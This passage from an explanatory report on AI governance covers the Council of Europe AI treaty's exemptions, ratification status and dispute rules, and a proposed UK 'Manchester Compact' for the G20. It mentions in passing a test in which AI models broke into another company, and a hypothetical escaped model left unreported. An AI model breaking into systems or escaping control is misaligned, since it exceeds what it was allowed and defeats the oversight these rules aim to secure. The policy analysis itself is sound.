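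The negotiators had considered a stronger treaty. Early drafts, described by Stoyanova (2025) in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covered AI activities by both public and private bodies and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft contained neither feature. Governments kept their positions confidential, so it is hard to say who was responsible, though critics have blamed the involvement of non-European states such as the United States. Stoyanova thinks that general wording does not necessarily mean weak duties, and that the treaty's principles could help courts develop human rights law on AI.

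The treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. It would therefore have a good chance of covering a test like OpenAI's, in which models broke into another company. Parties must also share relevant information about AI risks, including risks that have arisen in research (Council of Europe, 2024). This makes it partly an early-warning treaty for AI, but the duty applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline.

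The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. As of late October 2026, only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified it in the first days of December 2026, it would not have come into force until April 2027. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

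China did not take part in negotiating the treaty, so it could join only after the treaty is in force, and only if the Council of Europe invites it and every party consents. Parties that disagree about what the treaty requires must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. No court has automatic power to decide such disputes, and a victim's family cannot complain to any international body.

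### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal would at least bring the United States and China into the same negotiations. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the United Kingdom hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes both countries.

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails. Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public must be confident that AI is used for good and kept out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting,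 in Miami.

A European government most lacks quick reporting and outside checks when a model is internal or its developer is abroad. The compact is still only an aim, with no agreed text. G20 agreements are normally political promises, which a state can break without violating international law. A promise to report incidents could still be useful. If the United States had made one and then kept quiet about an escaped model, other governments could at least complain that it had broken a specific promise.

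Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That may be difficult to get, because TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all the G20 members backed an American-led position favouring existing regulators over new ones for AI, though they still disagreed about oversight and safety. Incident reports can go to an existing regulator, so countries may accept that part of the compact more readily than independent checks on developers.

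*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. Delaying the law carries a legal risk at home. Burnham has publicly warned that AI is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", so the government would struggle to tell the European Court of Human Rights that it had not foreseen the danger. If a patient died in a British hospital during the talks, the government could not use them to excuse missing safeguards.
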